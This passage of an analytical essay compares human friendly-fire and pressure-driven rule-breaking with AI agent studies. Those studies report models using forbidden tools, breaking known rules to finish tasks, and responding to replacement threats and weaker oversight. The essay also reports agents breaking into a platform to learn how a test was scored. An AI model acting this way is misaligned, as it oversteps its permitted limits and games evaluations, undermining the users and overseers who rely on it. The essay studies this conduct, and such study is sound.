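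Training exercises help somewhat in separating fear from uncertainty. At the US Army's National Training Center, tank crews attacked their own side less often at shorter ranges, where targets are easier to recognise, but the rate was high again at very short range. *Avoiding Fratricide* attributes this rise to the stress and confusion of close combat. Crews in these mock battles normally shoot at one another with lasers, so fear of death can hardly be the reason. They may still have felt stress, but they also had very little time to identify their targets.

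Air defence gunners in exercises were also much more likely to judge an aircraft hostile if the previous one had attacked them. Nobody taught them to do this. Attackers tend to come in groups, so an agent with no emotions would learn the same pattern from experience, even though it looks like jumpiness.

Wilson and colleagues also report the criticism that many shooters in the 1991 Gulf War attacked too quickly, although they were in no immediate danger and had time to check. Neither a mortal threat nor a deadline explains those shots very well.

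### Teams that lose track of one another

On 22 April 2004, after a vehicle broke down in Afghanistan, a unit of US Army Rangers split into two groups. The second group changed its route but couldn't tell the first because canyon walls blocked the radio signal. When the groups met, soldiers in the second killed Pat Tillman, a former professional American football player, and an Afghan militiaman fighting alongside him. Tillman had shouted that they were friendly and set off a signal grenade. The soldiers who shot him had just come under attack in the canyon, so they were probably frightened. They also had good reason to expect an enemy on the slopes and no way of knowing that half their own unit was there.

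Katherine Wilson and colleagues use this case to introduce a taxonomy of teamwork failures, because they think "poor coordination" is too vague to show an investigator what to fix. They divide the failures into communication, coordination and cooperation, and list questions for investigators to ask about each. The communication questions include whether people passed on information without being asked, and whether they checked that they had been understood. Coordination includes noticing and correcting a colleague's mistake. Cooperation covers attitudes such as trust in the team, which Wilson and colleagues admit are hard to establish after an accident, especially if the people involved have died.

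The taxonomy is a set of questions and does not show how common each failure is. But most of the questions under communication and coordination would also apply to a team of emotionless agents, since two machines that can't reach each other by radio would lack each other's positions too.

A British case from March 2003 shows that soldiers can make fatal identification errors without obvious panic. Near Basra in Iraq, the commander of a Challenger 2 tank saw hot spots through his sights and took them for enemy soldiers. He asked for permission to fire and got it. His first shell landed near two other British tanks and injured several crewmen. A few minutes later he mistook one of those tanks, which was reversing, for an enemy vehicle. His second shell hit the other tank and killed two men.

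The board of inquiry found that the brigade's planners had not known about a dam because it was missing from one series of maps. Nobody had properly briefed the crew on the boundaries between units. The tank's map, gun indicator and rangefinder were all slightly off, and accurate readings would have shown that the target was on the friendly side of a canal. The crew did not give a grid reference until its last report, so the officers who approved the shot misunderstood where it would land. The commander may have been afraid, but he followed a procedure that gave other people a chance to stop him, and they let him fire because they had the wrong information too.

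### Shots that people cannot hold back

Sometimes people recognise a friend and shoot anyway. In *Friendly Fire in a Simulated Firearms Task* (Kyle Wilson, Head and Helton, 2013), 13 people aimed a laser gun at a doorway, where an armed assistant in a balaclava stepped out every four seconds. A cap worn backwards meant an enemy, whom they had to shoot as quickly as possible, and a cap worn forwards meant a friend. The participants shot 33 per cent of the friends when 89 per cent of the appearances were enemies, but only 1 per cent when 11 per cent were enemies.

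An emotionless agent would also lean towards shooting if it expected an enemy nearly nine times out of ten. But the cap was clearly visible for about a second and a half, which should have been long enough to tell whether the person was an enemy. The researchers think that a movement repeated many times in quick succession becomes automatic, so people can't stop it in time even if they see that they should. People who responded faster made more of these errors. A machine would make them only if its designers let it start firing before it had finished checking.

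Mentally tired soldiers have more trouble holding their fire. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 infantrymen fired live rounds at targets that popped up for 0.6 seconds. They had to shoot at four targets in five and spare the rest. They fired at 32 per cent of the targets they should have spared after watching a documentary about trains, and at 48 per cent after 49 minutes of a dull computer task. Their aim was not measurably worse after the task.

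Fear seems to do almost the reverse, since its clearest effects in the police experiments were on aiming and movement. But the computer task may have trained the habit that later caused the mistakes, as well as tiring the soldiers, because they spent 49 minutes pressing a button for every digit except 3.

In *Examining cognition in action*, Zanesco, Denkova and colleagues (2025) gave 356 US soldiers a similar digit task and a drill in which life-size pictures of armed and unarmed people appeared for one second each. Soldiers who did better at the digit task were also better at holding fire in the drill. This correlation can't show that attention itself made the difference, but it does mean that some of the variation between soldiers can be measured in a quiet room with no threat.

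These experiments concern decisions made in about a second. Before an aircraft is shot down, several people usually exchange reports for a minute or more, so impulsive firing explains less in these cases.

### The Stark and the Vincennes

On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Iran and Iraq were at war, the United States was neutral, and American crews had little reason to expect an attack from Iraq. The Stark's crew tracked the jet and asked the pilot by radio to identify himself, but did not fire. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The Navy's inquiry found that the rules of engagement had already allowed the captain to defend his ship, and he lost his command. The United States then revised the rules to stress that captains could fire on an aircraft that showed hostile intent without waiting for it to shoot.

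A little over a year later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Crew members reported that the aircraft was sending a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and later that it was descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, had his crew radio warnings but got no answer. The ship fired two missiles. *Reflections on the Shootdown of Flight 655* records that they hit the airliner eight nautical miles away at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board.

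The ship's computers had tracked the plane correctly. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show an airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian code throughout. But the first public account repeated the crew's version. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the plane had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its usual air corridor. The Navy's investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, later found that it had been climbing at 10,000 feet, inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

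The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, found that Rogers had less than four minutes to assess it as a possible threat. The attack on the Stark had recently shown him what could happen if a ship failed to fire on an attacker. Suppose that the contact was either an attacker who would kill 37 people or an airliner carrying 290, and that all lives count equally. The ship should then have fired only if the chance of an attack was above 290/(290 + 37), or 89 per cent. If the crew's lives counted ten times as much as the passengers', the threshold would fall to 44 per cent.

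Rogers seems to have required proof that the plane was harmless rather than proof that it was hostile. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe telling reporters that the captain never received "the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the plane had not come to join the battle. One officer had warned that it might be a commercial flight, but under that standard the mere possibility would have counted for little.

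Fogarty thought stress and fixation on the task might have led some of the crew to distort the data unconsciously to fit the attack they expected. Arkin later used this "scenario fulfillment" in his argument for robots. The Pentagon acknowledged the errors but disciplined nobody. The only recommended censure was for an officer who had not properly checked the information he passed to Rogers, and the secretary of defence had it withdrawn.

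The best evidence that a crew without fear would have spared the airliner comes from another American ship, USS Sides, whose crew tracked the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. But the Sides was not in a gun battle, so its crew was less distracted as well as probably calmer.

Crowe, however, said that without the false F-14 signal, the plane would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he also said that the report of a descent reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers fired, after his commander had given him permission. If so, Rogers was close to firing before he heard the most badly distorted report, though a last-minute report that the plane was climbing might still have stopped him.

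Even the mistaken reports that the airliner was descending may have an explanation other than emotion. Some later analysts have noted that the ship's system gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a distant American military aircraft, which was descending. Even a calm crew member who asked about the old number would have received accurate information about the military aircraft instead of the airliner.

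The two cases also show how institutions punish or reward these mistakes. The captain of the Stark, who waited, lost his career, while the Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command of the Vincennes. Rogers could not have known in July 1988 that he would receive a medal, but he did know what had happened to the Stark's captain.

### Patriot and trust in the computer

The Patriot air defence system is closer to a real test of the question, because software classifies each contact before a person decides whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. *Avoiding Friendly Fire Incidents Through Performance Assessment* (Hawley, 2008) reports that 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements were fratricides.

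The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to base in March. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew on the ground had about a minute to react. They believed a missile was heading for them and could kill them if they failed to stop it, so they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's transponder had failed. The transponder, part of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, should have answered the battery's coded radio signal and shown that the plane was friendly. The battery had also not loaded a simpler set of codes that might have worked as a backup. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land could meet them. The designers had allowed for missiles from all over the world, but the crew only needed to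 worry about those Iraq might have.

Fear played no part in that classification. Patriot's software behaved like an agent that was poor at telling threats from non-threats and had a bad estimate of the base rate of threats. It made the kind of mistake that people often attribute to nerves.

The soldiers who fired may well have been afraid, but a calm crew would probably have fired too, because it would have had little evidence to overrule the computer. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had taught them little about spotting false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them because their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The board blamed the transponder, the criteria, the training and the procedures, all of which would have been the same for a crew without fear.

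In the second case, people played an even smaller part in the shot. On 2 April, a Patriot unit saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to fire yet. The system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile. The Patriots hit a US Navy F/A-18 that nobody had decided to shoot at, and killed its pilot. Readying the launchers was a reasonable precaution if a missile might be on its way, though an anxious person might have done it sooner than a calm one.

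Between the two incidents, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had locked on to him. Nobody was hurt. As at Kiska, one side's mistake gave the other a real reason to shoot.

The figure of 18 per cent makes Patriot look worse at telling friend from foe than it was. A US Defense Science Board task force pointed out in 2005 that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main fighting, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. It shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Because there were so few enemy missiles, those two errors made up almost a fifth of its engagements.

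By the same arithmetic, a silent transponder is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. Suppose there are 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile one, transponders fail on 1 per cent of friendly flights, and enemies never give the right reply. There will then be 40 silent friends for each silent enemy, so a silent contact is still almost 98 per cent likely to be friendly. *Avoiding Fratricide* points out that identification systems of this kind can identify friends but not enemies. The response to a silent contact depends on the crew's rules.

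The usual remedy, keeping a person in charge of the final decision, can correct the computer's mistakes only if that person knows something the computer doesn't. The Patriot crew had been cut off from most other sources of information, while the crew of the Vincennes had plenty, some of it wrong. More trust in the computer might have saved the Iranian airliner, while less trust might have saved the Tornado. Wilson and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on automated systems too much in some cases and too little in others. Operators therefore need to know which kinds of contact the system tends to get wrong, and the Patriot crews' training had left this out.

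Fear of missing a missile could also lead designers to write broad criteria. But designers who calmly judged a miss to be just as bad would write the same criteria.

### Flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for American retaliation. A few hours later, Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 took off from Tehran. An air defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot it down with two missiles, killing all 176 people on board.

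The operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. Iran's civil aviation authority later explained that the unit had recently moved and its crew had not realigned the system with north, leaving it about 107 degrees off. An airliner climbing away from the city therefore appeared to be approaching it from the south-west. The operator tried to contact his commanders, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval. A Revolutionary Guards general said the operator had ten seconds to decide. The general's own force had fired the missiles, so he had good reason to stress the lack of time.

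If the unit had failed to stop a real cruise missile, people at its target might have died. But the unit was close to a busy international airport, the authorities had not closed the airspace, and several airliners had already taken off that morning. Almost any aircraft in that part of the sky was likely to be civilian, even with an American attack possible that night.

Iran's report blamed the misalignment and the operator's failure to follow procedure. A Canadian government team, which investigated because many victims were Canadian citizens or residents, placed more of the blame on senior officials. It found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but held the Iranian authorities responsible for managing the unit poorly and leaving the airspace open.

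Removing the operator's fear would not have corrected the radar's alignment, but it might have made him wait for an answer from his commanders. Fear seems most likely to have mattered in that decision. An emotionless agent with orders never to fire without approval would have waited. But if it had been free to weigh the risks itself, the same false bearing and broken communications link could have led it to fire. A frightened operator with a correctly aligned radar would have seen a plane leaving the airport and probably let it go.

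### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American ships and aircraft had been fighting off drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the cruiser's captain mistook the jets for incoming anti-ship missiles. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and missed the other.

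Such a threat leaves very little time, since a missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. Failing to fire at a real attacker could also have killed far more people than firing at a harmless jet. If a missile would have killed 37 people, as on the Stark, and each jet carried two, the captain should have fired whenever the chance of a missile attack was above 2/(2 + 37), or about 5 per cent. If it would have killed all of the roughly 330 people on the cruiser, the threshold would have been about 0.6 per cent.

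With a threshold that low, an agent that cared only about minimising deaths would fire at a contact even if it was 99 per cent likely to be friendly. It would soon shoot down the carrier's own aircraft, since they return to the ship after every mission. Protecting both the pilots and the ship requires evidence good enough to tell a returning jet from a missile.

The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that this evidence had largely been available. It judged the decision to fire wrong given everything that people on the ship and in the rest of the carrier group knew. It criticised the captain's poor grasp of the situation, a lack of training with the group, and a watch team that did not challenge him firmly enough. It also described problems with the systems for identifying friendly aircraft. In Wilson and colleagues' taxonomy, much of this was a failure of information exchange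 and of backup behaviour, which means stepping in to correct a colleague.

A crew that had just been under attack may have been frightened, and fear may make people slower to question a captain. Junior sailors also keep quiet because of rank, or because they assume the captain knows more than they do. Calmer sailors with the same faulty equipment and lack of joint practice would still have had trouble recognising the jets. They might have spoken up sooner, but the investigation's findings don't show whether they would have.

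### Three jets over Kuwait

On the night of 1–2 March 2026, a day or so into the American and Israeli war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

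Some press reports said that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired the shots, although "air defences" suggests a missile battery on the ground. The difference matters for judging the role of fear, because a pilot alone in a cockpit, perhaps with the targets in sight, faces a different task from a crew reading a screen. Iran also flies American-built fighters, so a glimpse of the targets could have misled the pilot. Central Command did not explain in its statement what the shooter saw or how long the decision took, so the statement can't be used to judge whether a calmer person would have held fire.

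The loss of all three aircraft may have resulted from one wrong identification rather than three separate mistakes or wild firing. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes an informal rule that pilots call "guilt by association", in which they identify one aircraft as hostile and then treat the others in its formation as hostile. The rule is usually right, because enemies rarely fly in formation with friends. If the Kuwaiti shooter followed this rule, misidentifying one jet would have been enough to make all three targets.

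## Rule-breaking under pressure to finish a task

The people who shot down those aircraft believed they were firing at an enemy. People also ignore rules they know and accept, even where nobody is in danger. If the wish to finish a task can make a calm person do this, it might make an AI agent do it too.

### Students in a hurry

Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, studied trainee ministers at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk and walked to another building to record it, passing a man slumped in a doorway who coughed and groaned. Before setting out, some students heard that they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare.

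| What the student had heard | Offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 63% |
| The assistant is ready | 45% |
| Already late | 10% |

Only 40 students took part, and the percentages correspond to five of eight, ten of 22 and one of ten. Hurrying had a statistically significant effect, but its exact size is uncertain.

About half of the students were going to talk about the Good Samaritan, the biblical story of a traveller who helps a wounded stranger after two religious men have walked past. Of these, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of those who were going to talk about careers, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The students' religious attitudes also did not predict who helped.

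Fear is a poor explanation for these results because, however drunk or dangerous the man looked, he looked the same to students who were late and students who were not. Darley and Batson suggest two other explanations. Some students remembered the man afterwards but did not realize as they passed him that he might need help. Others seem to have decided not to stop because the experimenter was relying on them to arrive on time. These students seemed anxious, but only after they had walked past, so the anxiety may have been a result of their choice.

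An agent without emotions could fail in both ways. Under a short deadline it would have less time to examine the scene and, according to the speed and accuracy formula, would make more mistakes. If its instructions rewarded punctuality and did not mention strangers, it would also walk past a man it had correctly recognised as ill.

### Counting the dead

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to push forward, so they measured progress largely by how many enemy soldiers their units killed. A high body count helped an officer's career, and some units rewarded it with extra leave. Units could raise the count by reporting dead civilians as guerrillas.

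In Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,889 enemy fighters in the Mekong Delta. It captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 reported kills. Some guerrillas may have been unarmed or lost their weapons in the canals and rice fields. But an internal Army inquiry later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general, surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 per cent said body counts were often inflated.

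An officer can inflate a body count without being afraid. The killings are harder to explain, because soldiers in the delta faced mines and ambushes and often couldn't tell a farmer from a guerrilla. Comparing units that faced similar danger but different demands for high body counts would show how much the demands contributed. But the commanders who made those demands were mostly in little danger, and a machine told to maximise the body count would have had the same incentive to count every dead person as an enemy.

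Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, gave targets with a similar flaw to AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. In one scenario, the agent managed investments and had to keep its risky assets below a limit. None of the eight models tested exceeded the limit when a user asked them to. When nobody suggested exceeding it but the agent had a target for returns, two of the models did so in more than 90 per cent of the cases in which they acted.

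Those two models are an extreme case. Across all scenarios in which nobody asked for a violation, the eight models broke the rules between 10 and 30 per cent of the time. Some agents that complied at first began to break rules as the researchers raised their targets over 30 rounds. This may be because developers train models to refuse improper requests, and a target doesn't contain one.

### When only the forbidden tool works

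*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) put agents in situations where they could finish a task only by breaking a rule. Its 5,874 scenarios concerned cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and AI systems' ability to copy themselves and gain resources. Each agent had two simulated tools for its task. The instructions allowed one, forbade the other, and described the harm the forbidden tool would cause. The permitted tool then failed every time, with an error message explaining that the agent had not caused the fault.

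The agent could take up to 12 turns before it received a message pressuring it to finish. Up to 12 such messages followed, each more forceful than the last, and the later ones came from more senior people. The run ended when the agent used the forbidden tool or had received all the messages without using it.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool before any pressure | Used it by the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
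| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% |

When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" more than 99 per cent of the time. But they broke the rule much more often when the tool had a harmless-sounding name, even though the warning about it stayed the same. The average rate of rule-breaking by the end of the run rose from 46.9 to 64.2 per cent, and from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini. Like the students on their way to talk about the Good Samaritan, the models often didn't act on the principle in front of them.

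The rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent probably overstates the effect of pressure, because the lower figure covers only the opening stage of each run, while the higher one covers all 13 stages and so includes many more chances to break the rule. If pressure had no effect and GPT-4o had a 4.7 per cent chance of using the forbidden tool at every stage, it would have used the tool at least once in about 46.5 per cent of runs (1 − 0.953¹³), almost exactly the observed share.

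The timing of the violations suggests that the messages mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in fewer than 4 per cent of runs before the first message, and in roughly another 27 per cent between the first message and the second. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4o's violations came immediately after a message, without another attempt to use the permitted tool. But the experiment included no neutral messages that only gave the agent another turn, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the pressure rather than the extra turn.

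An agent without emotions could also obey the rule at first and break it later. Suppose the agent gains 10 points for finishing the task and loses 6 for breaking the rule. Using the forbidden tool then yields 4 points for certain, while one more attempt with the permitted tool yields, on average, 10 points multiplied by the chance that it works. The agent should keep trying the permitted tool as long as it thinks the chance of success is above 40 per cent. Each error message lowers its estimate, so it will eventually switch, although nobody has threatened it and its values haven't changed.

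Changing the rewards would change this result. If an honest report of failure were worth 5 points, the agent would stop and report the problem instead of using the forbidden tool. If it lost more than 10 points for breaking the rule, it would never do so. The models' explanations fit this kind of calculation, since the most common was that the task had to get done, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its choice.

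### Deadlines and threats to the agent

Sehwag and colleagues used six kinds of pressure, one in each run.

| Kind of pressure | What the messages described | Used the forbidden tool |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Growing losses for the organisation | 49.0% |
| Lack of oversight | Less monitoring and less risk of getting caught | 48.2% |
| Scarce resources | Less computing power, memory and reliable data | 48.2% |
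| Time | An approaching deadline | 46.4% |
| Threats to the agent | Reduced abilities or replacement | 45.3% |
| Power | More influence and authority for the agent | 42.8% |

Deadlines had a slightly larger effect than threats to the agent, although threats should have had the largest effect if the models broke rules to survive. Seven of the 12 models used the forbidden tool more often under deadlines, four did so more often under threats, and one showed no difference. GPT-4o used it in 44 per cent of runs with deadlines and 36 per cent of runs with threats. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 53 and 60 per cent.

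These results are weak evidence against a strong survival motive. We don't know whether a deadline of less than an hour is as severe for a model as a 99 per cent risk of replacement. Every run also included the same failing tool and the same demand to finish, which may have caused most of the violations regardless of what else the messages described. Experiments in which agents learn that they will be shut down test the survival motive more directly.

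Most of these pressures would also give an emotionless agent a reason to break the rule. A deadline makes it less useful to wait for the permitted tool to start working. Financial losses make failure worse, and weaker monitoring makes punishment less likely. Even a threat of replacement could matter to an agent that cared only about its task, since a replaced agent can't finish it.

### Urgency and the rules

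In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) measured how well agents followed rules while planning trips, using websites and software tools, and working through a medical scenario. In one task, the user had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, but the rules forbade air travel and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The correct response was to explain that the trip was impossible. After checking the trains, the agent reasoned that the urgency justified an exception and chose a flight. When the request did not sound urgent, the agent again found no permitted way to arrive on time, but it refused.

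The study's adherence score is the share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed at each step, averaged over the task. The success score is the share of tasks in which the agent reached its goal, even by breaking rules, or correctly refused an impossible request.

| Model | Adherence, low to high pressure | Success, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 to 0.322 | 0.131 to 0.092 |
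| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 to 0.328 | 0.122 to 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 to 0.397 | 0.481 to 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 to 0.468 | 0.663 to 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 to 0.545 | 0.609 to 0.690 |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits that conclusion because it broke more rules under pressure and completed more tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and completed fewer. Jiang and Tang suggest that the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, mostly lost track of the rules instead of deciding to override them. Similarly, some of the seminary students may have failed to recognise that the man needed help, while others may have chosen to keep going.

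Reminding GPT-4o of the rules did not make it more resistant to pressure. Under pressure, its adherence fell by 0.166 with ordinary instructions, by 0.172 when the instructions repeated the rules prominently, and by 0.180 when it first had to check its own plan for violations. These differences are too small to show that the reminders did harm.

Jiang and Tang then kept the urgent messages and failed tool calls from reaching the part of the agent that made plans. With this change, adherence fell by less in all three models they tested.

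| Model | Fall in adherence without shielding | Fall with shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.130 | 0.047 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.224 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | 0.166 | 0.146 |

Shielding removed 44 per cent of the fall in rule adherence for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 12 per cent for GPT-4o, a difference that may be due to chance. Most of GPT-4o's rule-breaking therefore seems to have come from something other than the urgent messages and failed tools, perhaps the conflict between the goal and the rules. The figure for Qwen3-32B overstates the benefit of shielding, because shielding also reduced that model's adherence when there was little pressure. Its adherence under high pressure rose only from 0.328 to 0.354.

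Jiang and Tang define this pressure as a property of the situation rather than a psychological state inside the model. The agent runs out of acceptable options while the consequences of failure get worse. As the example with points shows, such a situation could make an emotionless agent break rules, so they are right that we don't need to assume a psychological state to explain the behaviour.

But their experiments can't rule out such a state, because they measured only what the agents did and wrote. They are also inconsistent, since they describe one of their scores, which rates how far an agent's reasoning excuses breaking rules, as a way to capture "the internal state of agentic pressure". The shielding experiment doesn't settle the question either, because an urgent message might produce something like alarm in a model, but it also contains the information that failure would have serious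 consequences. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change a model's internal activity while keeping the task the same, as they have done with models that cheat on impossible coding tasks.

### Newer models and the instruction to finish

Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights, including recent ones such as GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The agents did office work for invented organisations while the user was away. In each of 97 scenarios, a rule prevented the agent from finishing the whole job. For example, the agent might have to make a set of payments when one lacked a required signature.

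In some runs, the researchers told the agent to finish the task and reminded it up to six times if it stopped early, but they did not threaten it.

| Where the agent found the rule | Broke it without pressure to finish | Broke it with pressure to finish |
|---|---|---|
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| In the user's instructions | 4.7% | 8.5% |

The agents had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it. When agents under pressure to finish broke a rule in a document, the document had already appeared on their screen in 98.3 per cent of cases. In 89 per cent of a sample of those cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning. Newer models therefore still break rules they know.

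Lee and colleagues also ran the kind of control that PropensityBench lacked. Each time an agent stopped, they sent it a notice with no instruction to continue. Violations did not change significantly in 23 of 24 comparisons, so extra turns alone seem to have little effect. Half of the additional violations under pressure came before any reminder, so the initial instructions to finish were apparently enough to cause them.

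The source of the rule mattered more than the pressure. Agents broke rules found in documents about five times as often as the same rules given by the user, although the consequences were identical. We might expect this from an agent whose training rewards doing what the user says. A soldier is in a similar position if his commander asks for kills every day and he knows the rules protecting civilians only from reading them.

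The models also differed widely. Under pressure to finish, GLM 5.3 broke 1 per cent of the rules in documents, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b broke 90 per cent. DeepSeek V4 Pro broke 6 per cent without pressure and 14 per cent with it. So some models usually keep to the rules despite a strong instruction to finish, even when this means leaving the job undone.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their most common reason was to learn how a test they were taking was scored, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary of work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

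### Leaving it to someone else

People may also ignore a problem because someone else could deal with it. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students join an intercom discussion in which another participant seemed to have a seizure. The other voices were recordings. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent reported the emergency before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who thought there was one other listener, and to 31 per cent among those who thought there were four. Darley and Latané called this diffusion of responsibility.

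Many of the students who did nothing had trembling hands or sweating palms when the experimenter came in, and they seemed more upset than those who had gone for help. Their distress may have made it harder to act, or they may have been upset because they hadn't acted. Either way, every student heard the same seizure, and their behaviour changed with the number of other people who might help. Darley and Batson note that personality tests had failed to predict who would help in experiments of this kind.

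Agents with no emotions could behave the same way. In the volunteer's dilemma, a game that the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, every member of a group of n gains b if at least one of them helps, but anyone who helps pays a cost c. A member who helps ends up with b − c. A member who does nothing gets b only if somebody else helps. Let q be the chance that any one member does nothing. The chance that at least one of the others helps is then 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. If all members follow the same strategy and sometimes help, helping and doing nothing must be equally good on average:

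b − c = b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1))

Suppose the burden of helping is a fifth of the benefit. A person alone will always help. In a group of two, each member helps 80 per cent of the time, and in a group of five, 33 per cent. The chance that nobody helps rises from 4 per cent to 13 per cent. These figures resemble those from the intercom experiment partly because a fifth is a convenient choice, but helping becomes less likely in larger groups whenever the burden is smaller than the benefit.

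In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for diffusion of responsibility among AI agents. They asked either a single agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

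No program could meet both the detection target and the cost target. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, and a program had to treat at least 27 of them to detect enough cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500, so the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and catching more cases.

Teams tended to make worse choices for the patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. But more capable models do not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3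 points.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem if they did notice. Averaged over the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference shrank to about 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours. This fits diffusion of responsibility, but the researchers only observed the behaviours and did not manipulate them. An agent that works on one part of a program may also miss a failure because it never sees the whole, much as army units fire on neighbours whose positions they don't know. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped to explain the gap for only one model.

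The attempts to fix the problem are better evidence, because the researchers decided which teams got which remedy. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change anyone's code. Teams with both did about as well on the sepsis task as single agents. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably bring teams up to that level. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not either, perhaps because each could still leave the work to the other seven.

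## Escalation between opponents who distrust each other

Opponents in a crisis each have to guess what the other will do while the other is guessing too. Two sides that both prefer peace may still fight if each suspects that the other is about to strike.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this problem its usual name in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), where he asked whether even rational players could fall victim to their expectations of each other. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), he illustrates the problem with a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave. But each may think that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first. By "fear" Schelling mostly means the belief that an attack may be coming,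 which an emotionless agent could also hold.

An invented game shows how such beliefs can build on one another. Each side either waits or strikes, and the table gives your side's result.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent strikes |
|---|---|---|
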